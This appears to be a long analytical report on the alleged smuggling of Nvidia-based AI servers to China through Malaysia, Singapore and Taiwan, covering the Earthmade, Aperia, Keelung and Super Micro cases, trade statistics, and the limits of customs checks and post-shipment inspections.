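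In January 2024 Lui allegedly emailed a partner to say that a Malaysian transshipment company wanted 70 servers with restricted chips. He attached a compliance form indicating that the company understood it could not sell or forward the machines to forbidden destinations. Later that month he sent an American manufacturer a purchase order for 27 of the servers. They contained H100s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), and would have held 216 chips in total if each server had the usual eight. They travelled from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. The packing list openly described 27 servers with controlled processors that could not go to China without a licence.

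In March a partner of Lui's acknowledged in an email to a Malaysian government official that all 27 servers had gone on to a buyer in China. If so, the machines spent at most a couple of months in Malaysia. The other 43 servers in the Malaysian company's request would have cost about $12 million at the same price, but public accounts do not trace them.

The Earthmade papers disclosed more than those in the other cases. They described the goods accurately, the packing list included a warning about the restriction, and the Malaysian company had acknowledged it. Under the rules at the time, a customs officer in Los Angeles who read every page would have had no obvious reason to hold the shipment.

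The public accounts describe the packing list, the purchase order and the emails, but not the export declaration. The table shows what each party on the route could ordinarily have seen.

| Observer | Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur | Kuala Lumpur to China |
|---|---|---|
| US customs | A declaration with consignee, destination, quantity and value | No filing |
| Carrier | The waybill, the weight, and the packing list if it was attached | The waybill for the onward shipment, with a recipient in or near China |
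| Malaysian importer | The machines, their serial numbers and the US restriction | The onward buyer and the instruction to ship |
| Bank | Payments to Earthmade from Malaysia | The Chinese buyer's payment, if the bank handled that side of the deal |

The carrier saw less than the table suggests. When forwarders combine consignments from several customers, the airline's own waybill may name only the forwarder at each end. The forwarders keep the detailed waybill, which names the real sender and recipient. An airline would have noticed the weight, since 27 servers weigh at least 2.7 tonnes, but heavy cargo between Los Angeles and Kuala Lumpur is ordinary. If different companies carried the two legs, neither would have known the machines' full route from California to China.

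The importer could see both legs of the route and had signed the promise not to send the machines on. A check based on the importer's account of its own conduct would therefore have relied on the party with the most to hide.

The evidence for the first leg is ordinary commercial paperwork, including the purchase order, the packing list and the bank records. The evidence for the second leg, as far as the public accounts show, is the email to the Malaysian official. The email is strange because in it the partner told a government that goods had gone where US law forbade them to go. The accounts do not identify the official's agency or explain why the partner wrote. If the email is genuine, an office in Malaysia had a written statement of the diversion about thirty months before the US indictment. It is unknown whether anyone there understood its importance or passed it on. The FBI thanked private-sector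 partners for their help with the case, which could mean a manufacturer, a bank or a forwarder.

Earthmade received more than $176 million from two shipping companies in Malaysia between January and October 2024, according to Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*. The servers were also going to Malaysia, so software that compared the two countries, the test that ALX failed, would not have flagged the payments. The anomaly was the payers' line of business. Shipping companies normally collect money for moving goods, but these two were sending a small computer dealer an average of $17.6 million a month. To notice that, a bank's staff would have had to look up the payers' business and question why a shipping company was buying servers.

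The public record is weakest on the end user. An FBI official said that Lui had allegedly sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of technology to the Chinese government. The description of the 27 servers mentions only a buyer based in China. The records published so far trace the machines only as far as a national border, and the FBI official's statement is the only public account of what happened after that.

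If the November 2026 licence requirement had applied in January 2024, BIS would have had a named end user to check before the servers left Los Angeles.

### Singapore on Nvidia's invoices

Export declarations are confidential, so outsiders often turn to published totals. The most quoted is the share of Nvidia's revenue that comes from Singapore. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia reported $23.7 billion of revenue from customers billed in Singapore, 18 per cent of its $130.5 billion total and more than the $17.1 billion from China. Billing location doesn't show where the chips went, but such a large figure for a country of six million people made it seem that they were passing through.

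According to the same annual report, shipments to Singapore made up less than 2 per cent of revenue, or at most $2.6 billion. The other $21 billion or more that Nvidia invoiced in Singapore was for goods delivered elsewhere, because large customers run their purchasing through offices there. Tan See Leng, then Singapore's second minister for trade and industry, told parliament in February 2025 that physical deliveries to the country were below 1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. In August 2025 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of the revenue billed in the latest quarter, and more than 99 per cent of the data-centre computing revenue billed there was for customers based in the United States.

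These explanations come from Nvidia and from a government with an interest in its reputation as a trading hub, and outsiders cannot audit them, but they are plausible. If an American cloud company's Singapore office pays for chips that go into a data centre in Texas, the purchase adds to the Singapore total even though the chips never enter the country.

The $21 billion gap therefore reflects where companies keep their purchasing departments. The smaller "shipped to" figure would not reveal diversion either, because it records the first place Nvidia delivers to, often a factory that builds servers. A chip that goes from Nvidia to a plant in Taiwan, then to Singapore in a finished server, and then to Shenzhen counts as a delivery to Taiwan.

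The California cases show that the billing figure can also mislead in the other direction. Earthmade allegedly bought its servers from American manufacturers, and ALX exported from El Monte. Nvidia probably billed those manufacturers in the United States, in which case its accounts record the chips in the 27 servers as American sales. Anyone searching the Singapore line for smuggling would have been looking at $23.7 billion of largely unrelated invoices. Even if the entire alleged Earthmade total of $300 million had fallen into that line in one year, it would have made up 1.3 per cent of it.

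### Taiwan's servers in Malaysia's imports

Customs statistics are a better starting point because they track goods rather than invoices. Taiwan assembles a large share of the world's AI servers and publishes its exports each month by goods code and destination. A surge in exports to Malaysia under the codes for computers shows that expensive machines are going there. Analysts have to infer from the value of each unit that these are AI servers, and a rise in export value may reflect more expensive models rather than more machines.

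Taiwan's export figures don't change if servers are later moved on from the country they were shipped to. In a hypothetical month, Taiwan records $1 billion of AI servers going to Malaysia, which is about 3,500 machines at the price Earthmade paid. Taiwan's statistics show the same $1 billion whether all the machines end up in Johor, the southern state where many of Malaysia's data centres stand, or 500 of them, worth $141 million, are diverted to Shenzhen a week later.

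Analysts could look for the missing 500 servers using mirror statistics, which compare the exports one country reports with the imports its partner reports. Malaysia's recorded server exports to China should rise by $141 million if the exporter uses the right code and the goods formally enter Malaysia first. Goods that only pass through a country in transit normally stay out of its trade statistics. A smuggler who declares the servers as computer parts moves their value to another line, where it mixes with a large, legitimate trade in electronics.

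China's import figures add another difficulty because its customs service attributes goods to the country where they were made. A server built in Taiwan and sent from Malaysia would count as an import from Taiwan. If it went through Hong Kong and crossed the border undeclared, it would not appear in China's import figures at all. Even in honest trade, the two sides' figures differ because countries usually include freight and insurance in the value of imports but not exports. On $1 billion of goods, a 5 per cent difference is $50 million, more than six times the value of the 27 Earthmade servers.

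National totals for data centre power can at least set a ceiling on how many servers a country could be using. Nvidia's own server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 3,500 of them would need about 36 megawatts before cooling. If a country imported that many each month but its data centres had only 36 megawatts to spare for the whole year, most of the servers would have to be in warehouses or abroad. This test would work poorly in Malaysia, because Johor alone has several hundred megawatts of data centres and builders keep adding more. At $282,000 a server, the whole alleged Earthmade shipment comes to a little over 1,000 servers and 11 megawatts, which is too little to detect given the uncertainty about how full the data centres are.

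Taiwan's figures would also have missed the two California cases, since both companies exported from the United States. The 27 servers belong in US exports to Malaysia, which the US Census Bureau publishes monthly by code and customs district, and they might have been noticeable there. If Los Angeles had otherwise sent Malaysia 1,000 ordinary servers at $5,000 each that month, the 27 would have raised the average price to about $12,300. Someone watching the series would have known that a few very expensive machines had left for Malaysia, but would have needed to see a company's import records, or the email, to learn that they had gone on to China.

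Under the licence requirement of November 2026, BIS will be able to compare such totals with its own records of how many servers it has licensed for Malaysia and how many have gone to American-owned buyers there under the reporting exemption. If Taiwan records far more AI servers going to Malaysia than the two combined, some exporters are shipping without permission. The comparison would cover only shipments into Malaysia, so it would not detect licensed servers that later left the country.

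## What Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan can see and prosecute

American agents could not raid the Malaysian company that allegedly received Earthmade's 27 servers, and Malaysian officers could have done so only if they suspected a breach of Malaysian law. Breaching a US licence requirement is not a crime in Malaysia, Singapore or Taiwan, so a prosecutor there who suspects that chips went on to China has to find a local offence committed along the way.

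### Three sets of laws

Singapore's export controls on strategic goods follow agreements among groups of exporting countries. Singapore Customs' *Joint Advisory* (2025) told traders in April 2025 that several countries had added "unilateral" controls on advanced chips, which are separate from those agreements. In February 2025, Tan See Leng told parliament that Singapore had no legal obligation to enforce such controls but expected companies to take them into account, according to Tiger Brokers' *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties*. The government also threatened "firm and decisive action" against offenders, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Singapore Warns Companies About Using It to Circumvent Other Nations' Chip Export* (2025), but it can act only on offences under Singaporean law.

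Singapore's prosecutors have relied mostly on fraud by false representation, under section 424B of the Penal Code, which carries up to 20 years in prison. They could also bring charges over false entries in trade documents. In June 2025, Singapore Customs and the trade ministry (MTI) reminded traders to state the country of origin accurately on import, export and transshipment permits (Singapore Customs and MTI, 2025).

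Since July 2025, Malaysia has had its own rule controlling the export, transshipment and transit of advanced AI chips of US origin. According to Malay Mail's *Customs bust RM52.9m AI server syndicate at KLIA Free Trade Zone* (2026), anyone planning such a movement must notify the trade ministry's Strategic Trade Secretariat at least 30 days ahead if they know, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, that the chips may be used for restricted activities. News agencies usually describe the rule more broadly, as a permit requirement.

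If the narrower version is accurate, an exporter with no grounds for suspicion does not have to file a notice, and officials must show what an exporter knew or should have suspected. US rules for shipments to Malaysia had a similar weakness until November 2026. But Malaysian prosecutors at least have an offence that covers moving the chips, and a notice filed on time would give officials a month to check the buyer.

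Breaching the US restrictions is not a criminal offence in Taiwan, and lawmakers and experts there want that to change, according to *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case*, an AFP report published by CNA. Taiwanese prosecutors therefore had to use general criminal law. When prosecutors in the port city of Keelung brought a case in August 2026, the charges were breach of trust, forging documents and embezzlement. Breach of trust broadly means betraying the interests of someone whose affairs one manages, such as an employer, so the charges largely concern wrongs by employees against their own companies.

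### Aperia and the 917 servers

Singapore's main case began with an anonymous tip-off. Police raided 22 locations on 26 February 2025 and charged three men the next day, according to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*. They were Alan Wei Zhaolun, chief executive of Aperia International; Aaron Woon Guo Jie, its head of sales; and Li Ming, a Chinese national who allegedly controlled an unrelated company, Luxuriate Your Life.

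The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) is the fullest official account. Between November 2023 and February 2025, Wei, Woon and Aperia's chief financial officer, Jenny Lim, allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers they were buying. Li allegedly told Super Micro in November 2023 that he worked for Luxuriate Your Life and that the company would keep its servers and lease them to other companies.

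| Date | Defendants | Charges |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February 2025 | Wei, Woon, Li | Fraud on server suppliers |
| 2 April 2026 | Lim | Conspiracy to defraud Dell |
| 1 and 6 July 2026 | The same four people | Further counts, including money laundering (Wei, Woon, Lim) and fraudulent trading (Li) |
| July 2026 | Aperia International, A-Speed Infotech, Aperia Cloud Services (II), Luxuriate Your Life | Fraud on server suppliers |
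| 13 November 2026 | Shi Bingzhe, Superphi, NJ Global Financial | Money laundering |

The Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026) reports that police had been investigating 22 individuals and companies since February 2025, more than they had charged.

In March 2025, prosecutors estimated the fraud involving Wei and Woon at $250 million and Li's at about $140 million, according to Malay Mail's *Singapore fraud case* (2025). They told the court that one of the companies under suspicion had paid Wei an eight-figure dividend and Woon a seven-figure bonus. Police later barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million, which they allege Wei bought partly with about S$38 million in criminal proceeds. Wei's lawyer called the charges mistaken, according to Infobae's *Singapur acusa a un quinto implicado en el caso de los servidores* (2026).

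The November charges extend to two of Aperia International's customers. Police allege that Superphi and NJ Global Financial bought 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, with reasonable grounds to believe that the servers were the product of Aperia's fraud. Superphi faces six counts and NJ Global the other 35. Shi, who was a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global, faces one count for each transaction, for consenting to the purchases as an officer of the firms. The next hearing is on 4 January 2027.

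All of these charges depend on what Aperia told its suppliers. Persuading Dell to sell a server by making a false statement is an offence whatever happens to the server afterwards, so prosecutors do not need to establish whether the machines ended up in Johor or Shenzhen. They have to show what the buyer told Dell, which Dell's own correspondence can establish, and that the buyer knew it was untrue. If Aperia sold 917 servers to two other companies, those sales are strong evidence that it was not their end user. The money-laundering charges rest on the same alleged lie, because goods obtained by fraud count as benefits of crime, and would fail if the court found that Aperia had deceived nobody.

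The charges also do not establish what was inside the machines. Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*, a Bulgarian report based on Singaporean coverage, puts the total value of the 917 servers at more than $100 million and says the authorities do not claim that every one held Nvidia chips. The average is about $109,000 per server, compared with $282,000 for each of the Earthmade servers. The batch probably mixed expensive AI machines with cheaper ones, although the true average could be higher because the report gives only a minimum total.

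### The destination Singapore could not confirm

On 3 March 2025, K Shanmugam, Singapore's minister for home affairs and law, showed reporters a map of the servers' route from American suppliers to Singapore and then to Malaysia. He said "we do not know for certain at this point" whether Malaysia was the final destination, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference with Mr K Shanmugam* (2025). He said there was some basis for assuming that the servers had gone elsewhere, but declined to speculate. He could not say how many servers there were, and said only that they "may" have contained Nvidia chips.

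He also raised the possibility of a second fraud, against Singapore's own agencies, because customs-related documents filed with them might have misstated the servers' ultimate destination. None of the fraud charges announced by November 2026 concerned those documents. The home affairs ministry's statement of 12 November 2026, reported in The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026), helps to explain why. Police were investigating whether servers that passed through Singapore had left Malaysia for another destination, contrary to the declarations. To find out, they had to compare the declarations with records in the countries where the servers came from and where they went, and they did not hold those records.

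This probably explains why the Aperia case is so narrow. Singapore could prove a false statement to a supplier largely with documents and witnesses at home, but it needed help from abroad to prove that the stated destination was false. Some of the servers Aperia bought have reportedly turned up in Shanghai, but the court does not need to find that they did.

Singapore's customs officers had a chance to notice the servers as they left, but the government attributes the investigation to the tip-off, which led to raids some fifteen months after the first alleged false statement. *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (Gao and Hawkins, 2025) cites a December 2024 report in The Information that Nvidia had asked Dell and Super Micro to check that customers in Southeast Asia still held the servers they had bought. Aperia allegedly went on deceiving suppliers until February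 2025. The results of any audit of its purchases are not public.

Press reports often connect the case with DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company whose January 2025 release set off a US inquiry into how it had obtained its chips. The Straits Times' *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* still says that the case came to light after that inquiry. Shanmugam said that the two were unrelated and that the tip had not come from any government. The informant's identity and motives are unknown, though the publicity about DeepSeek may have prompted them to write to the police.

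### Servers in the Kuala Lumpur free zone

On 5 June 2026, Malaysian customs officers inspected a warehouse in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur International Airport and found 72 servers with advanced AI chips before they left the country. The officers valued the servers at RM52.9 million, or about $13 million. The shipping papers described them as "computer components" and listed Malaysia as a transit point on the way to another Asian country. Officers summoned the freight forwarder and opened an investigation under section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act.

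On 15 October, customs officers found 30 more servers in the same zone, worth RM49.5 million. They were being shipped from one Asian country to another, this time as "electronic components", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport*. Aspalila Ag Tuah, the airport's customs director, said officers suspected that the network behind the June shipment was involved. Customs had called in a Malaysian firm that facilitated the consignment but had reported no arrests by 28 October, according to AviationPros' *Malaysian Airport Customs Seize $12.1 Million in Suspected Smuggled AI Chips*.

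Customs has not disclosed what prompted either inspection. Officers might have acted on a tip, a request from another government, a mismatch between the weight and the description, or a routine search. Five days after the June seizure, the same customs office found drugs in a consignment declared as computer spare parts. Officers may already have been opening goods with such descriptions, or they may have found the drugs by chance. Without knowing what prompted the inspections, nobody can tell whether the two seizures came from a method that customs could repeat.

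Goods can wait or change planes in a free trade zone without formally entering the country, so neither shipment would normally have shown up in Malaysia's trade statistics. The documents were also unreliable, and officers found the servers by inspecting the goods.

The June servers were valued at about $180,000 each and the October ones at about $400,000, so the second batch probably contained newer chips, or customs valued it differently. Aspalila linked at least five cases to the network, with seizures worth more than RM100 million in total. The June and October shipments add up to RM102.4 million, so unless the total was rough, the other cases involved little hardware.

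Malaysian customs has withheld the chip model, the country of manufacture, the final destination and the intended recipient, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. China is the obvious guess for the destination. The ongoing investigation is a fair reason to withhold these details, but outside observers have only a count and a value, which is too little to match the servers with a sale or an export record elsewhere.

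The Malaysian government has denied that the country is a hub for smuggling AI chips. It investigated reports in 2025 that a Chinese company was using Nvidia servers in Malaysia and found no evidence of illicit trade, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*. In the Earthmade indictment, however, US prosecutors describe a March 2024 email that told a Malaysian official that 27 servers had gone on to China. The email may never have reached the people who later investigated.

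*Malaysian Customs Seize RM49.3 Million Worth Of AI Servers At KLIA Airport*, on the local technology site Lowyat.NET, goes too far in taking the October seizure as proof that the 2025 restrictions are not working. Customs caught 102 servers in two seizures that the new rule gave it grounds to make, and nobody knows how many passed unnoticed before or since. An increase in seizures could come from more smuggling or from more searching.

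Malaysia also plans to require data centres to disclose their chip imports and power use, and officials could check one against the other to some extent. If the 72 June servers had been eight-H100 machines, they would have drawn up to about 730 kilowatts, so officials could question an operator that declared them but used very little power. Where a neocloud owns the machines and a landlord owns the meter, officials would need records from both companies. The comparison would not have caught either airport shipment, since neither was bound for a Malaysian data centre.

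### The Keelung indictment

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, in northern Taiwan, indicted nine people over 130 Super Micro servers fitted with Nvidia's B300 chips. They allege that 74 of the servers reached mainland China. The accused include an Nvidia manager surnamed Chang, two Super Micro employees, and one employee each from the Taiwanese companies Albatron Technology and Chief Telecom. Chang may be the first Nvidia employee known to face legal action over chip smuggling, Bloomberg reported in *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe*, published in The Business Times.

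*串谋走私AI服务器至大陆 台起诉英伟达美超微员工等九人*, an article in Singapore's main Chinese-language newspaper, Lianhe Zaobao, describes the checks that the group allegedly had to pass. Nvidia had to approve the buyer and put it on a list of permitted customers. The buyer had to declare the end use and end user and promise not to resell, and both Nvidia and Super Micro reviewed the documents. An order of eight or more servers also triggered a site inspection.

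Prosecutors say the plan began in February 2025, when a server trader surnamed Chen, now a fugitive, and his general manager arranged to control a Japanese company and use it as a transit point. From July they allegedly recruited people with inside knowledge of the checks. A Super Micro sales manager told them what the reviewers would ask for and approached Chang about an allocation of servers. A distributor advanced the money for the servers so that reviewers would not look into its source. Others made it appear that the servers were running in a Taiwanese data centre, in case an inspector came. Chang allegedly concealed that the buyer lacked funds and that a mainland company was paying.

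Super Micro approved the sale and delivered the servers in three batches in January and March 2026.

| Batch | Servers | Alleged route | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 16 | Taiwan to mainland China | Arrived |
| First and second | 50 | Through Indonesia | Arrived |
| Third | 8 | Through Japan and Hong Kong | Arrived |
| Third | 56 | Towards Japan | Taiwanese customs stopped them |

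Taiwan's customs service therefore stopped 43 per cent of the servers, but only after 66 had left. Sixteen of those allegedly went straight from Taiwan to mainland China, a route on which the paperwork at the Taiwanese border should have offered the best chance of catching them. Press accounts of the indictment do not include the description on the export papers or the reason for the later stop.

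Chen and his manager allegedly cleared $21,205,531 after paying for the 74 servers they sold, or nearly $287,000 a machine. Prosecutors say the two Super Micro employees received sales bonuses of about $63,000 and $84,000. They want five years in prison, the legal maximum, for both employees and Chang, and are seeking lighter sentences for two defendants who confessed and cooperated.

Lenovo said its customer in the Houston case had lied to it, whereas the Keelung prosecutors allege that some people on the seller's side helped the buyer lie. If an employee tells the buyer how to fill in the seller's forms, the records can look complete, and a stricter form would not help. Chang has not been convicted, and prosecutors have not accused Nvidia or Super Micro of wrongdoing. Nvidia says its employees "have every incentive" to work with customers on compliance and that it will help Taiwan's authorities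 resolve the allegations.

### Following the goods abroad

Taiwan's prosecutors have published the longest trail of the three, from the sale in Taiwan through Indonesia, Japan and Hong Kong to mainland China. They probably traced it more through the people they investigated than through foreign customs. Two defendants had confessed, and the prosecutors stated the profit to the exact dollar, which suggests that they had the trader's financial records. Their jurisdiction also covered the trader, the sellers' staff and the data centre, so much of the scheme's paperwork and most of its known participants were within reach. The trail ends with the servers' arrival in China, and the public accounts don't identify a final user.

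Singapore's investigators could examine the intermediaries but not the whole chain. "We have no visibility beyond our borders," Shanmugam said in March 2025, and he asked the United States for the suppliers' records and Malaysia for information about where the servers had gone. Malaysia's trade ministry said the next day that it was working to establish whether anyone had broken Malaysian law, according to Bernama's *Govt To Determine Any Laws Breached In Alleged Shipment*. This was hard to establish because the servers had arrived before the July 2025 rule existed, so an onward shipment with accurate papers may not have been an offence in Malaysia.

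Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that by November 2026 Malaysia was working with Singapore and the United States and examining whether a subsidiary of Megaspeed had re-exported servers. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there was no evidence that it had. Neither the Malaysian inquiry nor Singapore's fraud case has publicly established that any of the hardware reached China.

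Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs complains that the US company Super Micro gave Singapore's police "limited cooperation". Officials raised this with their US counterparts in July 2025 and, from September, repeatedly asked the Justice Department and the FBI for help, with little result. US agencies had also volunteered little information. According to the ministry, Singapore first learned of American interest in Megaspeed on 24 June 2025, when US inspectors visited the company, although the Commerce Department had opened its inquiry the year before. When US prosecutors announced another chip-diversion indictment in March 2026, an opposition member of parliament asked whether Washington had told Singapore of any local involvement. Shanmugam replied that it had not, in the ministry's *Investigating breaches of other countries’ export controls* (2026).

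Super Micro dealt differently with Taiwan. In its *Taiwan Business Update* (2026), a letter to customers dated 1 July, the company said it was not a target of the Taiwanese investigation and had been providing information to the authorities. Its reasons for treating the two governments differently are not public. In Taiwan it could present itself as a victim of its own staff, whereas the Singapore inquiry concerned customers whose orders it had accepted, and the answers might also matter to investigators in the United States. American officials often withhold evidence while a criminal case is open, so their silence does not prove they had no interest in helping.

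US lawmakers have been more critical of Singapore than of their own agencies. According to HeadTopics' *Singapore charges fifth person in Nvidia chips fraud case*, they urged strict licensing in a January 2025 letter for countries unwilling to crack down on shipments to China, and singled out Singapore. Shanmugam answered that Singapore had acted on its own initiative, that the charges were serious, and that the servers had gone to a country other than China. The first two points are fair, since no foreign government had asked for the raids and the fraud offence carries up to 20 years. The third is weak evidence against diversion to China, because Singapore would also see the servers go to Malaysia if they were being diverted through Southeast Asia.

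He also argued that Singapore's laws were adequate and that the remaining problem was enforcement along a chain of countries. The Aperia case partly supports him, because fraud law was enough to charge five people and six companies. But fraud law applies only when someone lies. If a Singaporean trader with no ties to China had bought H100 servers in 2024 without making any promise about their use, and then openly exported them to Shenzhen, he would have broken US law but not committed the offence charged in the Aperia case. When a seller insists on an end-user statement and the buyer lies in it, Singapore's prosecutors have a possible basis for a fraud charge, even if the seller believed the lie.

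## Inspections of installed servers and the Super Micro case

A seller or a government that doubts an end-user statement can send someone to inspect the servers, but the visit takes place on premises the buyer controls, usually on a day the buyer knows in advance. In the largest American case by value, which involves over $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers, prosecutors say a buyer in Southeast Asia set up replicas for inspectors after sending the real machines to China.

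### How an inspection works

The seller's right to inspect comes from its contract with the buyer. If the buyer refuses a visit, the seller can stop supplying it but cannot force an inspection. Police and customs officers in the host country can enter under local law, while BIS needs the host government's consent and, in practice, the company's. BIS's main leverage is its power to restrict future trade. Under a policy it announced in October 2022, if a host government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which makes exporting to it harder. After another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List, which is much stricter.

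BIS makes two kinds of end-use check. In a pre-licence check, an officer finds out whether the customer named in a licence application exists and could plausibly use the goods. In a post-shipment verification, an officer goes to see the goods after they arrive. Before November 2026, BIS received no licence applications for most AI servers bound for Southeast Asia, so nothing prompted pre-licence checks on those servers, and BIS had to decide for itself which buyers to visit for post-shipment verifications.

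Because the company must consent to the inspection, it usually gets days or weeks of notice. The inspector works from a list of what the seller shipped, ideally with each server's serial number. He counts the boxes or racks, reads some or all of the serial numbers, and compares both with the list. He may also ask for the building's lease and the names of the customers who use the machines.

| What the inspector does | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
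|---|---|---|
| Counts boxes or racks | About the right number of objects is present | Whether they are working servers |
| Reads serial numbers on the labels | The labels match the sales records | Whether the labels belong to those machines |
| Opens the case | Accelerators are inside | Whether they work, and whether they are the ones the seller installed |
| Switches the server on and reads the chips' own identifiers | These particular chips are present and working | Who uses them, and where they will be next week |
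| Reads the lease | Someone has drawn up a contract for the space | Whether the landlord would confirm it |

A sticker whose serial number matches the inspector's list does not prove that a server is genuine, because the buyer received the same numbers on its packing lists and could have copied them onto fake stickers. The identifiers stored inside the chips are harder to fake, and software can read them remotely or on site.

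BIS has few people to inspect installed servers. Its reports from the early 2020s describe roughly a dozen export control officers stationed abroad and about 1,000 to 1,500 end-use checks a year across all controlled products, from machine tools to aircraft parts. One officer in Singapore covered Southeast Asia and Oceania. These numbers may have grown since. But an officer who managed two checks a week would complete about a hundred a year, so most buyers of AI servers in the region could expect no visit.

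### The buyer that prosecutors call Company-1

On 19 March 2026 a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against three people connected with Super Micro. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company, sat on its board and ran business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office. He is not the Nvidia manager of the same surname whom prosecutors in Keelung charged that August. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which follows the indictment closely, gives the case number as 1:26-cr-00100-ER.

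The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged method. Liaw and Chang had executives of a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan. They then went to Company-1, and a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The American export declaration for servers sent through Taiwan would ordinarily have covered only the leg to Taiwan, with a part of Super Micro as the recipient.

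Company-1 allegedly bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025, with chips including the H100, the H200 and the newer B200. Prosecutors have not alleged that all of the servers went to China. Their most specific figure is for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth of servers allegedly went there.

In early 2025, Liaw allegedly wrote to a Company-1 executive, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China*). The timing fits the mid-May compliance date of the AI Diffusion Rule. Honest buyers in the region had the same reason to hurry, so a rush of orders that spring would not have distinguished Company-1 from them.

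The company's growth was more unusual. It was already Super Micro's eleventh-largest customer in the 2024 fiscal year, with purchases of $99.7 million. The alleged diversions in April and May 2025 were worth five times that amount. At Earthmade's alleged price of $282,000 a server, $2.5 billion would buy nearly 8,900 servers, which would need about 90 megawatts to run, not counting cooling. Newer servers cost more but also draw more power, so the actual requirement was probably of the same order of magnitude.

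A 90-megawatt power supply is difficult to hide or fake. Prosecutors say that Chang helped to produce false lease agreements suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases. An inspector who only read the leases would have found nothing wrong, but could have checked with people outside the buyer's control by telephoning the landlord or asking the local electricity company whether it supplied 90 megawatts to that address. It is not clear from the public accounts whether anyone tried this.

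### Three inspections

As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and began audits, according to the indictment. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds and weaken the audits. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor who worked for Super Micro to carry out the first audit in late 2024.

The company planned a more rigorous audit for August 2025. By then, prosecutors say, the servers on the list had already gone to China, and the defendants had filled Company-1's warehouses with "dummy" servers, non-working replicas in Super Micro's packaging. The U.S. Department of Justice says thousands were staged for compliance staff, while Gerut reports hundreds for that audit. Sun allegedly estimated that the job would need about 100 people and several forklift operators. An operation of that size would have had many witnesses, but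 no public account mentions any coming forward.

After the audit, Sun allegedly texted Liaw that it had gone smoothly and had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Liaw replied, "That's spectacular!" and placed new orders within days. The count comes from Sun, whom prosecutors accuse of staging the scene, and Super Micro has not published its own audit record. The indictment also alleges that Super Micro's compliance worker was elsewhere during the audit, being entertained at Company-1's expense, so it is unclear who counted the units.

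Even an accurate count would have been of limited use. At Earthmade's price, 2,107 servers would be worth about $594 million, roughly a quarter of what Company-1 bought over the two years. The public accounts do not give the audit's scope, so the rest may have arrived later, been at other sites, or not been on the list. An auditor can tell these possibilities apart only by starting from the seller's complete record of sales to that customer and checking where each machine is.

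Most of the units were also still in cartons instead of installed in a data centre. Accelerators lose value quickly as newer models appear, so a buyer with a real data centre has a strong reason to install them soon after delivery. Hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of uninstalled servers should have prompted questions about when and where the buyer would switch them on. Data-centre construction often runs late, so the delay could have been innocent, but a builder or a power company could have confirmed that.

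In December 2025 BIS sent an officer for a post-shipment verification. Prosecutors say Sun and another broker prepared some of the same replicas beforehand, moving labels and serial-number stickers and repacking the units in the manufacturer's boxes. During the visit Sun allegedly introduced himself as "Michael" from Company-1's law firm and answered the officer's questions. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that, according to the indictment, he made false statements to the officer about servers that had already gone to China.

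Neither the Justice Department nor press accounts of the indictment indicate whether the officer believed him. The department says only that the replicas were staged "in an attempt to pass" the inspection. The officer may have left satisfied, or may have gone there because investigators already suspected Company-1. If so, prosecutors also got a false statement to a federal officer from the visit, which is easier to prove than where a server went.

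### What contradicted the labels

Surveillance cameras recorded the two men preparing the replicas in December, and the Justice Department published stills. The footage is the best evidence so far that the units were fake, because it doesn't depend on the labels or on anyone's account. The department has not said who operated the cameras or when investigators obtained the recordings. If the cameras belonged to the warehouse, the footage was on the inspected premises, but an inspector who came to count boxes would have had no particular reason to ask for it.

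The other main source is the defendants' encrypted messages with Company-1 and the brokers. Prosecutors say the messages discussed how many servers to order, where in China to send them, and how to hide the scheme from Super Micro's compliance team and US authorities. The messages link the orders to the destinations in China, which the camera footage cannot do. How the government obtained them is not public either.

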